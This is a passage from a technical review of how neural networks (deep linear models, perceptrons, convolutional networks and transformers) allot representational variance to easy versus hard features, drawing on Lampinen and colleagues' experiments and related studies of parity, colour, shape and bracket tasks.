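The perceptrons in the sweep have one more layer of weights than hidden layers. For linear networks with two, four and eight hidden layers, the formula gives ratios of 6.3, 9.2 and 11.8.

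In the formula, the ratio depends only on a layer's relative position in the network. In a network with eight layers of weights, the ratio is 1.4 after the first layer, 4 after the fourth and 16 at the output. The ratio is also 4 in the middle of a network with two layers of weights. Depth appears to matter because the penultimate layer of a deeper network is relatively closer to the output, where the ratio is higher.

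If the model's explanation also holds for Lampinen and colleagues' perceptrons, the easy feature's advantage should grow from layer to layer, and networks of different depths should have similar gaps at the same relative position. Their sweep measured only the penultimate layer, so testing these predictions would require measuring the variance shares at every hidden layer.

Width doesn't appear in the formula. Saxe and colleagues allow each hidden layer to be any size, although a layer with fewer units than modes limits the network to the strongest modes. So in both the model and the sweep, depth increases the gap and width makes little difference.

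This agreement doesn't explain the sweep, because the formula produces a gap only when one target is stronger than the other. In the experiments, each feature has two equally common values and its own output, so the targets are equally strong. A linear network also can't learn parity from the bits, because parity isn't correlated with any single bit. If the network had an extra input containing the parity, the two strengths would be equal and the ratio would be 1 at every layer, whatever the depth.

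Two equally strong modes can have unequal variances for part of training if the product ab starts larger for one of them. Consider a network with one hidden layer and s = 1 for both modes, where ab starts at 0.01 for the first mode and 0.0001 for the second. The network has half learned the first mode at 2.3τ, when that mode has about 50 times as much variance in the hidden layer as the second. It has half learned the second at 4.6τ, and the variances end up equal once it has fully learned both.

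Depth makes this temporary dominance last much longer. If all the layers transmit the mode equally strongly, the product u of their factors follows:

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With L = 2, this is the equation Saxe and colleagues solve for one hidden layer. With more layers, a weak mode grows more slowly relative to a strong one, because each layer's change depends on the product of many small factors. With the same starting products, 0.01 and 0.0001, the second mode lags behind the first by 2.3τ with two layers of weights, 45τ with four and 161τ with eight. The lag depends on the starting weights being small. Saxe and colleagues also found starting conditions under which a very deep network needs only limited extra time to learn.

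A longer lag might help explain why smaller starting weights increased the gap in the perceptron experiments. But lag alone can't explain why the gap lasted. In this model the hard feature eventually catches up, while the standard perceptron kept its tenfold gap even after it had learned both features.

The two cases also have different loss functions. Squared error gives the outputs a fixed target, so the first mode stops growing and the second can reach the same level. The perceptrons used a cross-entropy loss, which has no such target, so an easy feature could keep growing while the network learned the hard one. But this growth slows as the network becomes more confident, so it isn't clear that it could maintain a tenfold difference. The many ways of computing parity probably matter more, and they have no counterpart in a deep linear network, which never has to compute anything nonlinear.

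Some evidence suggests that the model's learning times carry over to nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues trained linear and tanh networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output values generated with a branching tree. The tanh network learned the modes at times close to those the equations predict, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the task. Their task was to learn stronger and weaker linear relations, which is very different from learning a bit and a parity.

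### Very wide networks

The width result in the linear model depends on the assumption that training starts with small weights. Suppose instead that a mode of strength 1 starts with a = 10 and b = 0. Because a² − b² must stay at 100, training ends with b close to 0.1 and a at 10.0005, so the first layer barely changes. A mode of strength 4 with the same starting weights ends with a at 10.008. The two modes have almost the same variance in the hidden layer because that variance comes mostly from the starting weights, not from what the network has learned. If the weights had started small, the ratio of the variances would be 4.

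Researchers call this lazy training, because the network learns its task while its hidden features stay almost fixed. In rich training, also known as feature learning, the hidden features change to suit the task. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the output weights among the factors that determine whether training is lazy or rich.

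Width can matter because a wide layer can change the output through many tiny adjustments. Suppose a layer has n units with a typical activity of 1, and each output weight is either 1/√n or −1/√n. The output changes by 1 if each unit's activity shifts by 1/√n in the right direction, because n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. This shift is 0.125 in a layer of 64 units but only 0.01 in a layer of 10,000.

The effect on the variance share is even larger. If the units shift up when a feature is present and down when it is absent, the shifts contribute a total variance of n × (1/n) = 1, compared with n for the existing activity. The shifts make up about 1.5% of the variance with 64 units and 0.01% with 10,000. If the output weights are 1/n instead, each unit has to shift by about 1 to have the same effect on the output, and the shifts make up half the variance at any width. Whether a very wide network has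 dominant learned features can therefore depend on how its weights are scaled. The learning rate also matters, so a comparison of widths is incomplete unless it specifies both.

Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on synthetic data and larger networks on small images, using a scale factor to control how much the hidden layers learned relative to the output weights. Test accuracy improved in both lazy and rich training, so it couldn't be used to distinguish them. Instead, the researchers measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using only a few random projections of a layer's activity. If fewer projections are enough, the layer can hold more separable classes, which means it has a higher manifold capacity.

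Richer training increased this capacity more. But capacity measures how separable whole classes are, so it can't show how the variance divides between an easy and a hard feature. The scale factor could still be useful for studying dominance, because it changes how much the hidden features change during training without changing the size of the network.

The perceptron sweep didn't test lazy training. Its widest layer had 512 units, its penultimate layers had at most 128, and it didn't compare different ways of scaling the weights with width. Its results are also good evidence that the networks learned their hidden features. An untrained network with random weights has no bias toward particular inputs, so a bit copied across four of 64 inputs should account for about 6% of the variance or less. In the trained standard perceptron, it accounted for over 50%.

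The networks' success at parity is stronger evidence that their hidden features changed. Choosing four bits out of 32 gives 35,960 possible parities, all uncorrelated. If the hidden features stay fixed, training on 4,096 examples can only combine 4,096 output patterns, one for each example. These patterns are the same whichever four bits define the parity, so on average they can account for at most 4,096/35,960, or 11%, of a parity's variation. With 64 inputs, the limit is 0.6%. If the sweep used the standard 4,096 examples, networks that generalized well on parity almost certainly changed their hidden features.

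The sweep therefore shows that width has little effect in networks that learn their features, over a fourfold range of widths. In a very wide network that trained lazily, the variance shares would stay close to their starting values. The easy bit would probably still have a larger share than the parity, but both shares would be small. The network also couldn't generalize well on the parity without far more examples, so the comparison would no longer be between two features it had learned equally well.

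The experiment with smaller starting weights comes closest to testing how lazy and rich training affect dominance. Smaller weights generally push a network towards rich training, and they increased the easy feature's advantage. This suggests that dominance comes from changes to the hidden layers during training rather than from the random starting weights. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only three starting scales with five seeds each, and because smaller weights also increase the lag between learning one feature and the next.

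## Colour, texture and shape in convolutional networks

The easy and hard features in the perceptron experiments differ in the calculation they require, but the inputs are lists of bits with no spatial layout. In images, features can also differ in how far apart the relevant pixels are. A network can detect an object's colour from any single pixel inside it and its texture from a small patch, while shape usually depends on parts of the outline that lie further apart. Experiments with these three features found that the easiest dominates in one kind of convolutional network and the hardest in another.

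### Decoding colour, shape and texture in 2020

Hermann and Lampinen built their Trifeature data set from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each picture is 224 pixels wide and shows one object within a randomly placed 128-pixel square. They rotated the shape and the texture independently by up to 45 degrees, and designed the textures so that a 10-pixel square was enough to tell them apart. They made 100 versions of every combination, for a total of 100,000 images. For the first experiments, they selected training sets of 3,430 images in which the three features were uncorrelated.

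The study compared AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers like those of a perceptron, while ResNet-50 has 50 layers and residual connections. Even before the networks were trained, a linear decoder could read colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of both at better than chance, which was one in seven. Colour was the most decodable, then shape, then texture. The decoder read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50.

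Colour is naturally easier to decode than shape in a convolutional network. A filter with random weights usually responds differently to red and green, and the difference remains after a pooling step averages over positions. A shape's effect on any one unit changes as the object moves and turns, so a weighted sum of units identifies the shape less reliably.

In the untrained AlexNet, all three features became less decodable through the fully connected layers, possibly in part because those layers were narrow. Hermann and Lampinen reduced the two hidden ones to 29 units each for this task, while AlexNet's last convolutional layer normally outputs 9,216 numbers, so the decoder had far fewer inputs. They left the effect of this width to later research.

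All of this concerns decodability, not variance share, so the decline through AlexNet's upper layers doesn't show whether colour's share rose or fell there.

The order before training did predict which feature a network would favour when two features predicted the same label. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both showed the preference for colour over shape described earlier, and both favoured shape over texture. Harder features also led to less consistent representations. In representational similarity analysis, two networks trained to report texture had a similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.62 for two trained on shape. Two untrained networks were about as similar as the two trained on shape. This fits the earlier explanation for XOR, that a network can compute a harder feature in more ways.

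### A plain network and a ResNet

Lampinen and colleagues measured variance shares in networks that learned colour, texture and shape at once. Each feature had ten equally common values and its own output, so differences in variance share couldn't come from frequency or the number of values. The shapes and textures were simpler than in the 2020 study, and the objects varied in position but not in rotation. They trained 32 networks of each kind on 8,192 images with the Adam optimizer.

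The first kind was a plain convolutional network that alternated convolution with mean pooling. It had four or five convolutional layers (the paper lists five channel counts but only four filter sizes). The second was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They added a 512-unit hidden layer on top so that its final stages would resemble the plain network's. They measured both networks at the final pooling layer, where the convolutional part ends, and at the penultimate layer.

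In the plain network, colour strongly dominated at the pooling layer and less strongly at the penultimate layer, as expected from the perceptrons. In the ResNet, shape strongly dominated at the pooling layer and somewhat less at the penultimate layer. The paper's bar charts show the sizes of these gaps, but its text describes only their direction.

Both networks learned colour first and shape last, so the reversal in the ResNet isn't explained by a difference in which feature was easy. In the plain network, colour quickly took the largest share of the variance and kept it. In the ResNet, colour also led at first, but shape soon overtook it. Measurements taken early enough in the ResNet's training would therefore have shown the usual dominance of the easy feature.

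The gap narrowed when a perceptron was trained on parity first, which suggested that a feature gains variance by being learned early. The ResNet learned colour early, but colour still lost its lead. Something in this network therefore outweighed both colour's simplicity and any advantage it gained from being learned early.

The choice of layer also matters. In the plain network, a hidden layer follows the pooling layer, so shape could have a low share at the pooling layer because the network hasn't finished computing it. This can't explain why colour still has the larger share at the penultimate layer, where the outputs are weighted sums of the activity.

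### Relations between objects

A network can recognize colour, texture and shape by matching templates. To include features closer to parity, Lampinen and colleagues made images with three objects. The networks output the colour, texture and shape of the object on the left and, for each of these features, whether the two objects on the right matched. As with XOR, the colour of one object alone gives no information about whether the two colours match. The researchers also split the ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes arbitrarily into two groups each, so that all six outputs had two possible values.

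At the pooling layer of both kinds of network, the basic features generally took up more of the variance than the relations did. By the penultimate layer, all the differences were very small. Lampinen and colleagues consider the advantage of basic features over relations more consistent than the order among the basic features.

The gap at the pooling layer may partly reflect where the network computes the relations. If the pooling layer represents the colours of the two right-hand objects in separate units, the next layer can compare them. These colours are intermediate results and don't count towards the relation's share of variance, just as the count of bits doesn't count towards parity's. The penultimate layer is therefore the fairer place to compare the two kinds of feature, and the difference nearly disappeared there. The perceptrons still had a tenfold gap between a bit and a parity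 in the corresponding layer.

### Fewer labels and more objects

The relational task also changed the order of the basic features in the ResNet, where colour and texture now had larger shares than shape, as they did in the plain network. The task differed from the original in several ways, so Lampinen and colleagues trained more ResNets to test these changes separately. In one experiment, they kept the single object and only reduced the labels to two groups. In the other, they used the three-object images, but the network reported the properties of the left-hand object and could ignore the other two.

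| Objects in the image | What the ResNet reports | Features with the larger shares |
|---|---|---|
| One | Ten colours, textures and shapes | Shape |
| One | Two groups of each | Shape, by a smaller margin |
| Three | Two groups of each, for one object | Colour and texture |
| Three | The same, plus three relations | Colour and texture |

The third row shows that the order can change without the network computing relations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the binary labels and the extra objects may both contribute, with the objects having the larger effect.

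The weaker result with binary labels could partly come from the measure. If a layer still has ten distinct averages for the ten shapes, an arbitrary split into two groups of five captures only a ninth of the variance among them, on average. Every feature's share of the variance would then shrink by about the same factor, and the gaps between the shares would shrink too, even if the activity hadn't changed. The number of values a feature can take has larger effects in transformers.

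The reversal with three objects must have a different cause. The two distracting objects add activity unrelated to the reported features, which increases the total variance and lowers every share, but this can't change the order of the three shares because they have the same denominator. The network must therefore have represented the left-hand object's features differently. One possible reason is that units that respond to a large area also receive input from neighbouring objects, which makes their response to a single outline less distinct. Colour and texture would suffer less because they can be identified from smaller areas. The follow-ups don't test this explanation.

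### Do residual connections favour features spread over a large area?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the ResNet's preference for shape comes from its residual connections combined with the large area over which a network has to gather information about shape. They note that their transformer encoders with residual connections similarly gave relatively more variance to features that involve more of the input. They don't give a detailed mechanism, and a simple argument would predict the opposite, since residual connections can carry early information such as colour to the upper layers unchanged.

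Their residual perceptrons still favoured the easy bit, so residual connections alone don't cause the reversal. This test doesn't rule out the suggestion, which concerns an interaction with spatial extent, because a list of bits has none.

On the three-object images, colour and texture had larger shares than shape, even though the ResNet still had its residual connections and shape still required information from a larger area than colour. This is a bigger problem for the suggestion, which could at best hold for images without clutter. In the 2020 results, ResNet-50 also made colour more decodable than shape when both predicted the label, so residual networks don't favour shape in every setting. This evidence is weaker because it concerns decodability in networks that needed only one of the two features.

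It also isn't certain how large an area the networks used to recognize shape, because the objects didn't rotate and a single corner might be enough to distinguish some of the ten shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) separates local shape from global shape for a similar reason. It tests networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by suppressing one type of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.92 without colour, 0.80 without texture and 0.83 without global shape, but only 0.28 without local shape. A state-of-the-art version with the same number of parameters scored 0.62 without local shape, so networks of the same type can depend on it to very different degrees. These scores measure how much the output depends on each type of information, not how much of the variance in the representation it takes up.

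A more basic weakness of the comparison between the plain network and the ResNet is that they differ in much more than residual connections. ResNet-18 has more than three times as many layers, and its units can respond to a larger part of the image. The filter sizes, strides and pooling steps given for the plain network imply that a unit near the top covers a window roughly 70 to 160 pixels wide, depending on how one reads the incomplete list. The window in a standard ResNet-18 is 435 pixels wide, which would cover the whole image if the images were the same size as in 2020. If shape requires a wide view, this difference alone could help the ResNet represent it.

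Standard ResNets also use batch normalization, which the description of the plain network doesn't mention. It rescales each channel to a common variance during training, so it directly changes the quantity being measured. Suppose colour drives one channel with an activity of 3e and shape drives four channels with an activity of h each, where e and h are each +1 or −1. Colour contributes a variance of 9 and shape contributes 4. After each channel is rescaled to a variance of 1, colour contributes 1 and shape still contributes 4, although the layer contains the same information and the next layer can adjust its weights to give the same outputs. A real ResNet then applies learned scales and adds the results of several blocks together, so the equalization is only partial. But normalization could still increase the share of variance from a feature that occupies many channels relative to one that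 drives a few channels strongly.

Removing the residual connections from the ResNet-18 and keeping everything else the same, including the normalization, would isolate their effect. If shape still dominated, something else would have to explain it. Varying the size of the objects would test the other half of the suggestion, because shape should lose some of its advantage when the whole outline fits within a small window.

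### Variance inherited from the pixels

Colour may dominate in the plain network because it already accounts for more of the variance in the input images, rather than because it is easy to compute.

Suppose each image has a background of 0 and a single object whose colour is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Every pixel has a 20% chance of lying inside the object, whatever the object's shape, and therefore has a variance of 0.2. A pixel's average is 0.2 for one colour and −0.2 for the other, so colour explains a variance of 0.04, or 20% of the total. The average image for each shape is blank because the two colours cancel out. Shape therefore explains none of the variance, even though it is visible in every image.

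In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) measured this kind of difference in Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, and 90% of the digits in each group had the colour matched to their label. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the raw pixels, and digit group accounted for 16.61%.

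The real difference between colour and digit group is probably much larger than these figures suggest. The two have a correlation of 0.8, so part of the digit group's share comes from colour, as in the earlier example of correlated features. If the digits themselves contributed nothing, the digit group would still appear to explain 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, which is only about 0.3 percentage points below the 16.61% reported. Such a small remainder is expected because the average image of the digits 0 to 4 looks much like the average image of 5 to 9. It doesn't mean that the images contain little information about the digits, and a regression on all ten digits would explain more.

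Li and colleagues argue that networks learn high-variance features of the input first. They prove that, for an approximation to a two-layer network at the start of training, the main directions in the network's gradients lie within a certain angle of the main directions in the data. The limit on this angle depends on the most similar pair of inputs, so it can be too loose to be useful for images. If two pictures are nearly identical and no direction holds more than 30% of the variance, the theorem allows any angle. Their experiment is more informative, showing that the two largest principal components of the raw pixels mostly reflected colour, as did those of a fully connected network's gradients before training.

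Colour's initial advantage didn't always last. When Li and colleagues trained on the whole data set at every step, the gradients for different images still separated by colour at the end of training, but with batches of 128 images the gradients separated by digit group instead. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, and their test accuracies were 97.1% and 98.1% respectively. Colour and digit group predicted the same label, and the analysis measured gradients rather than hidden activity, so the results don't show how the variance would be divided in a network that had to report both features.

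Lampinen and colleagues don't report how much pixel variance their colours, textures and shapes account for. Colour probably accounted for considerably more than shape, because the objects appear at random positions, which should make the average images for different shapes look alike. This difference would help to explain why colour led early in training in both networks. It can't explain why shape later dominated in the ResNet, and it makes that result more surprising.

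The perceptron experiments have less of this problem. Every input bit has the same variance, so an easy feature that depends on one bit draws on a quarter as much input variance as a parity feature that depends on four. The easy feature still dominated in that version of the experiment. The perceptrons therefore provide stronger evidence for an effect of complexity than the plain convolutional network does.

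The change between layers offers a weak clue about where the dominance of colour comes from. The linear model in the previous section can also describe features that start with unequal variance in the input but have equally strong outputs. If the input variances are v₁ and v₂ and the weights start small, the ratio of the two variances after l of L layers is:

(v₁/v₂)^(1 − l/L)

In a linear network with four layers of weights, if one feature starts with 16 times as much variance as another, the ratio falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 at the output. An advantage inherited from the input shrinks from layer to layer, while one caused by a stronger output grows. Colour's advantage in the plain network shrank between the pooling layer and the penultimate layer, as an inherited advantage would. But shape's advantage in the ResNet also shrank, and it almost certainly wasn't inherited from the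 pixels. A linear network also couldn't recognize shapes at random positions, so its behaviour may not carry over to these networks.

An experiment that equalized the input variance would give a clearer answer. One could use more similar colours, and fix the objects' position so that the average images for different shapes differ more, until colour and shape account for equal shares of the pixel variance. If colour still dominated in the plain network, its advantage would have to come from being simpler or learned earlier. If the gap disappeared, the original result would mostly reflect the images. The experiment would also have to record how quickly the network learned each feature, because these changes make colour harder to recognize and shape easier, which could by itself shrink the gap.

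## Transformers trained on letter strings, brackets and sentences

The perceptrons and image networks in the previous sections output all their answers at once, from a single layer. The transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained read a string and then output their answers one after another, which changes what a variance share means. The order of the answers and the number of values each answer can take also matter in these experiments.

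### The model and the two places measured

Lampinen and colleagues used transformers with a four-layer encoder and a four-layer decoder. Each token's vector had 128 numbers. Each layer had four attention heads and a perceptron with 512 hidden units. The training sets ranged from 16,384 letter strings to 131,072 bracket strings.

They measured variance shares in the encoder and the decoder. In the encoder, they joined the last layer's vectors for all the tokens into one long list, so a string of 40 letters gives 40 × 128 = 5,120 numbers. In the decoder, they took the 128 numbers from which the network computes an answer, at the position where it gives that answer.

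The decoder measurement resembles the one at the perceptron's penultimate layer, because the answer is a weighted sum of the measured activations. But each feature's share comes from a different position. In a perceptron, all outputs use the same vector, so the shares of independent features can't add up to more than 100%. In the decoder, each answer has its own vector with its own total variance, so an easy and a hard feature could each account for 90% of the variance at their own positions, or each for 5%. A larger share for the easy feature means only that it accounts for more of the variance at its position than the hard feature does at its own. Because this doesn't leave less variance for the hard feature, the tenfold gap in the perceptron has no direct counterpart here.

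### Letter strings

The simplest task is close to the perceptron experiments. Each string has 40 letters drawn from A to I, divided into eight chunks of five. The network reports one feature of each chunk by comparing the chunk's opening letters with a target such as A, B, C. There are three kinds of feature:

- **Exact match**, on when every letter agrees with the target. Four features of this kind use targets of one, two, three and four letters.
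- **All but one**, on when exactly one letter disagrees. This works like XOR, and three features use targets of two, three and four letters.
- **Parity of matches**, on when an odd number of the letters agree. One feature of this kind uses a target of four letters.

At least one letter in every chunk is irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues balanced the features so that each was on in half the strings. They trained transformers on 128 data sets, randomizing the order of the eight answers in each. Without the random order, an effect of position could look like an effect of difficulty.

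In the decoder, simpler features took up larger shares of the variance, as in the perceptrons. The number of letters also had some effect, but without a clear pattern.

The parity feature is easier here than it was for the perceptrons. A random letter matches the target only one time in nine, so strings with an odd number of matches nearly always have exactly one, and strings with an even number usually have none. If all nine letters start out equally common, a network that only checked for any match would be right about 96% of the time. The parity of four random bits allows no such shortcut. The shortcut would meet the 95% accuracy that Lampinen and colleagues generally required, but every network in their dropout experiments on these strings was more than 99% accurate, so those networks must have learned more than the shortcut.

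The order of the answers also affected the decoder, where features that the network reported earlier generally had larger shares of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues don't explain this, but a transformer decoder normally receives its earlier answers as input, which may be enough to produce the effect. Suppose the current answer contributes a variance of 4, unrelated activity contributes another 4, and each earlier answer, being independent of the current one, adds 0.5. The first answer then has a share of 50%. The eighth has a share of only 4/11.5, or 35%, because the seven earlier answers enlarge the total, even though the network represents it just as strongly. Alternatively, the network may learn earlier answers sooner. Comparing the variance that each answer contributes, without dividing by the total, would help distinguish these explanations.

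In the encoder, by contrast, every feature had a small share of the variance, and output position made little difference. Shares were larger for features that used more letters and smaller for more complex features.

An encoder could produce all of this by passing its letters on unchanged. Suppose the last layer contains only the original letters, and each letter has its own direction of equal length in the token's vector. If the letters are equally common to begin with and each feature is balanced as described, the shares can be calculated exactly.

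| Feature | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| All but one | – | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Parity of matches | – | – | – | 0.2% |

The shares are all small because each feature involves only a few of the 40 letters. They grow with the number of letters a feature involves because a four-letter match fixes all four letters. They fall with complexity because individual letters are harder to predict from a complex feature. For example, a given letter matches the target 26% of the time when the parity is odd and 4% of the time when it is even.

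So the encoder's pattern adds little support to Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that residual connections favour features that cover more of the input. Residual connections carry the input letters to later layers, but longer targets already have an advantage in the letters themselves. Measuring the variance shares in an untrained encoder would show how much training adds.

### Brackets

The bracket task requires the network to work out a hierarchy. The strings are balanced, meaning every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type in the right place. They use 20 types of bracket, with up to ten levels of nesting and at most 64 tokens per string.

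The network reports five features, which a short example can illustrate:

( [ ] [ { } ] )

The first bracket is round. The maximum depth is three, because the curly pair is inside a square pair, which is inside the round pair. The first bracket at that depth is curly. There is one root, the outermost pair. The maximum branching factor, which is the largest number of pairs directly inside another pair, is two. Only the type of the first bracket can be read without working out the structure.

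Across 32 trained networks, this simplest feature took up a substantially larger share of the variance in the decoder than the features that depend on structure. The most informative comparison is with the type of the first bracket at maximum depth, because both answers are bracket types and differ mainly in whether the network has to find the right bracket first. The paper is inconsistent about how many values the answers can take. Its main text describes the first bracket's type as a two-way classification, but its appendix describes it as one of 20 classes. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two types if the network output both in the same way, but it could affect comparisons with the other three features.

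Maximum depth had the largest share in the encoder. Lampinen and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that the early layers of transformers strongly represent depth in bracket strings. The way the share is measured probably contributes too. The type of the first bracket appears in only two tokens, the bracket and its partner, while maximum depth is related to the depth of many tokens, because a string that reaches level eight must pass through all the levels below it. If each token's vector contains that token's own depth, maximum depth will predict activity all along the joined list of vectors.

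This experiment is less well controlled than the others. Its features aren't independent. For example, the branching factor is by definition at least as large as the number of roots, so their shares of variance can overlap. Longer strings also tend to have more roots, so Lampinen and colleagues controlled for length. Without this control, the numbers changed but the broad pattern stayed the same.

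The networks also didn't learn all five features perfectly, so a structural feature might have a low share of the variance because some networks learned it badly. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether a feature took up more variance in the networks that were more accurate on it, and found no clear relationship. But accuracy on each feature varied little between networks, so the check could have missed a relationship.

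### Sentences

For the third task, Lampinen and colleagues generated English sentences from a small grammar. Some sentences nest one noun-verb pair inside another, as in "the dog that the cats chase sleeps", while others place the pairs one after the other. The network classifies each sentence's structure, tense (past or present) and tone (positive, neutral or negative). It also outputs which nouns play particular roles, such as the main subject, and whether each is singular or plural.

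Sentence structure took up the largest share of the variance in the encoder, although it has only two values. Like bracket depth, it affects much of the input, because it changes which kinds of word appear where.

In the decoder, the identities of the nouns had by far the largest shares of the variance, larger than that of tense. An advantage for easy features would not predict this, because tense is much easier to find than the main subject. The grammar gives all the verbs in a sentence the same tense, so any one of them is enough to identify it. To name the main subject, the network has to work out the structure of the sentence and ignore the other nouns.

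Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers. The network needs a separate output for each noun it might name, but only two outputs for the tense. Two other comparisons support this explanation. A noun's identity took up a much larger share of the variance than whether it was singular or plural, although the network has to find the same noun to answer either question. Tone, which has three possible values, also took up a larger share than tense, which has two.

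A small example shows how extra values can add variance. Suppose the layer has one direction for each possible answer, and each output equals the activity along its own direction. For every input, the correct answer's direction has activity a and the others have none. The outputs go through a softmax, the standard function that turns them into probabilities. With K equally common answers, the correct one gets a probability of 99% when a = ln(99(K − 1)), and the answers contribute a variance of a²(1 − 1/K). If unrelated activity at the same position has a variance of 10, the result is:

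| Possible answers | Activity needed for 99% confidence | Variance from the answer | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 51% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 41.5 | 81% |

The variance grows because ruling out more alternatives takes a stronger signal, and because ten separate points along ten directions are more spread out than two points. The network can use constant activity, which adds no variance, to rule out words that are never correct at a given position. The example suggests why the extra variance might be common, but it isn't inevitable, because a real network could use larger output weights instead of larger activity.

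The effect is large enough in these sentences to outweigh difficulty, so a fair comparison of an easy feature with a hard one requires both to have the same number of values, as in the letter-string task. The noun results also call for caution about the 2025 summary by Lampinen and colleagues that transformers have "similar types of biases" to perceptrons. This describes the decoder well for letter strings and fairly well for brackets, but the easiest feature didn't have the largest share of the variance in the decoder for sentences, or in the encoder for brackets or sentences.

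### Training one feature at a time

In the perceptrons, learning a feature first increased the variance it took up. To test this in transformers, Lampinen and colleagues trained 48 networks on the letter strings, adding one feature at a time. They introduced each new feature gradually over 100 passes through the data, while still training on the features the network had already learned.

Learning order made a noticeable difference, more in the encoder than in the decoder. The decoder's differences seemed weaker than the perceptron's. In the encoder, the ranking of the features changed little after the network learned the first few. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the encoder's vectors may by then have been good enough for the decoder to find the remaining features, leaving little reason to change them. The effect of learning order can't come from the letters themselves, so it is evidence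 that training shapes the encoder beyond the copying described above.

The decoder was less stable. Learning each new feature disrupted the earlier features' shares, which then recovered. The disruption grew as the network learned more features. Shares also fell slightly towards the end of each stage, probably because weight decay kept shrinking the weights.

Even so, as the network learned new features, those it had already mastered tended to take up larger shares of the variance, rising in steps. The easy feature's variance similarly grew in the perceptron while the network was learning the hard one. In the transformer, using the same weights at every position may also contribute, because a change that strengthens one answer can strengthen the others. This would also explain why a feature's share often started to rise before the network had received any training on it.

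That early rise makes it hard to manipulate learning order cleanly in a transformer. Training on one feature also prepares the network for the others, so the last feature in the schedule isn't entirely new when training on it begins. This may partly explain why order has a weaker effect in the decoder.

### Dropout

Dropout removed or reversed the easy feature's advantage in perceptrons trained to convergence with Adam and several other optimizers, but not in the transformers. When Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on 64 sets of letter strings, the differences between features stayed fairly consistent with dropout on, even at convergence. These transformers used AdamW, so combining dropout with an optimizer that adapts its step sizes doesn't always produce the reversal.

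The result fits Lampinen and colleagues' view that a reversal is less likely in larger models trained on more complex tasks, but the way the decoder gives its answers could also explain it. If dropout narrows the gap between easy and hard features in perceptrons by disrupting the cancellation of a strong easy signal, it has less to disrupt in the decoder. The decoder reads only one feature at each position, and the vector there doesn't have to contain easy features from other chunks.

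Training a transformer to give all its answers from a single vector would distinguish between these explanations. If dropout then reduced the gap, the separate positions would probably explain why it didn't before. If the gap remained, model size or task complexity would be a better explanation.

### Perceptrons and transformers on the same parities

The two architectures are hard to compare across the experiments above because the tasks also differ. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained both on the same data. Every feature in his study is the parity of half the bits (rounded up) in a d-bit string, and the network has to learn which half. More bits make the feature harder because the number of possible subsets grows, from 70 with eight bits to 12,870 with 16.

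Paren also varied how reliably a feature predicted the label, from 60% to 100%. He added noise by flipping one relevant bit in some strings. A single flip reverses the parity, so for parity features the noise has the same effect as a wrong label.

The perceptron had three layers, and the transformer had three blocks. The transformer was a small decoder-only model, similar to GPT, that read the bits as a sequence and gave one answer at the end. In the main experiments, both networks trained for up to 10,000 steps on batches of 256 strings.

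With 8,000 noiseless examples, both architectures reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples, the perceptron learned 22-bit parities, but the transformer got worse. The table gives the transformer's accuracy on new strings, where 50% is chance.

| Training examples | 14 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% | 90% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 24,000 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
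| 80,000 | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| New examples at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The transformer failed in two ways. With 2,400 examples and 18 bits, it memorized the data, getting 99% of the training strings right but scoring close to chance on new ones. With 80,000 examples, it was at chance even on the training strings. It had trained on each string only about 32 times, compared with more than 1,000 times in the smaller set, and hadn't learned the feature by the end of training.

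When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data, more data helped the transformer too. It learned 20-bit parities from 240,000 examples, using 300,000 steps. So the failure in the table was due to slow learning. He also argues that larger data sets remain harder to learn from even when the network sees each example equally often. At 22 bits, the transformer got 90% of the training strings right with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000. This is weak evidence that it learned the parity more slowly, because a small set is easier to memorize. The network with more data did better on new strings, getting 70% right compared with 60%.

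When the feature was unreliable, perceptrons often memorized the noisy training data, while transformers more often learned the underlying parity. But increasing the number of bits hurt transformers more than perceptrons. Paren reports that larger data sets widen both differences.

Paren also tested features that compete to predict a single label. Five easy parities each matched the label 60% of the time, and one harder parity always matched it. A majority vote of the easy parities would be right about 68% of the time, so a network could make some progress without the hard feature. With 8,000 examples, both perceptrons and transformers generally failed to learn the hard feature once it had ten or more bits. When trained on new strings at every step, the perceptrons improved throughout, while the transformers often did worse. With only two competing features, the two architectures performed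 much more similarly, so the contrast depends on the task.

### How far the comparison goes

The two networks in Paren's study differ in size and training as well as architecture. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptron. It was trained with dropout, weight decay, gradient clipping and a third of the perceptron's learning rate, while the perceptron had neither dropout nor weight decay. Paren says that he chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some features and fail on others, and that he didn't intend the study as a head-to-head evaluation.

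The transformer's dropout and weight decay both discourage memorization, which was the perceptron's problem with noisy data. Its resistance to noise may therefore come partly or wholly from this regularization. Training the perceptron with the same regularization would be a simple way to test this.

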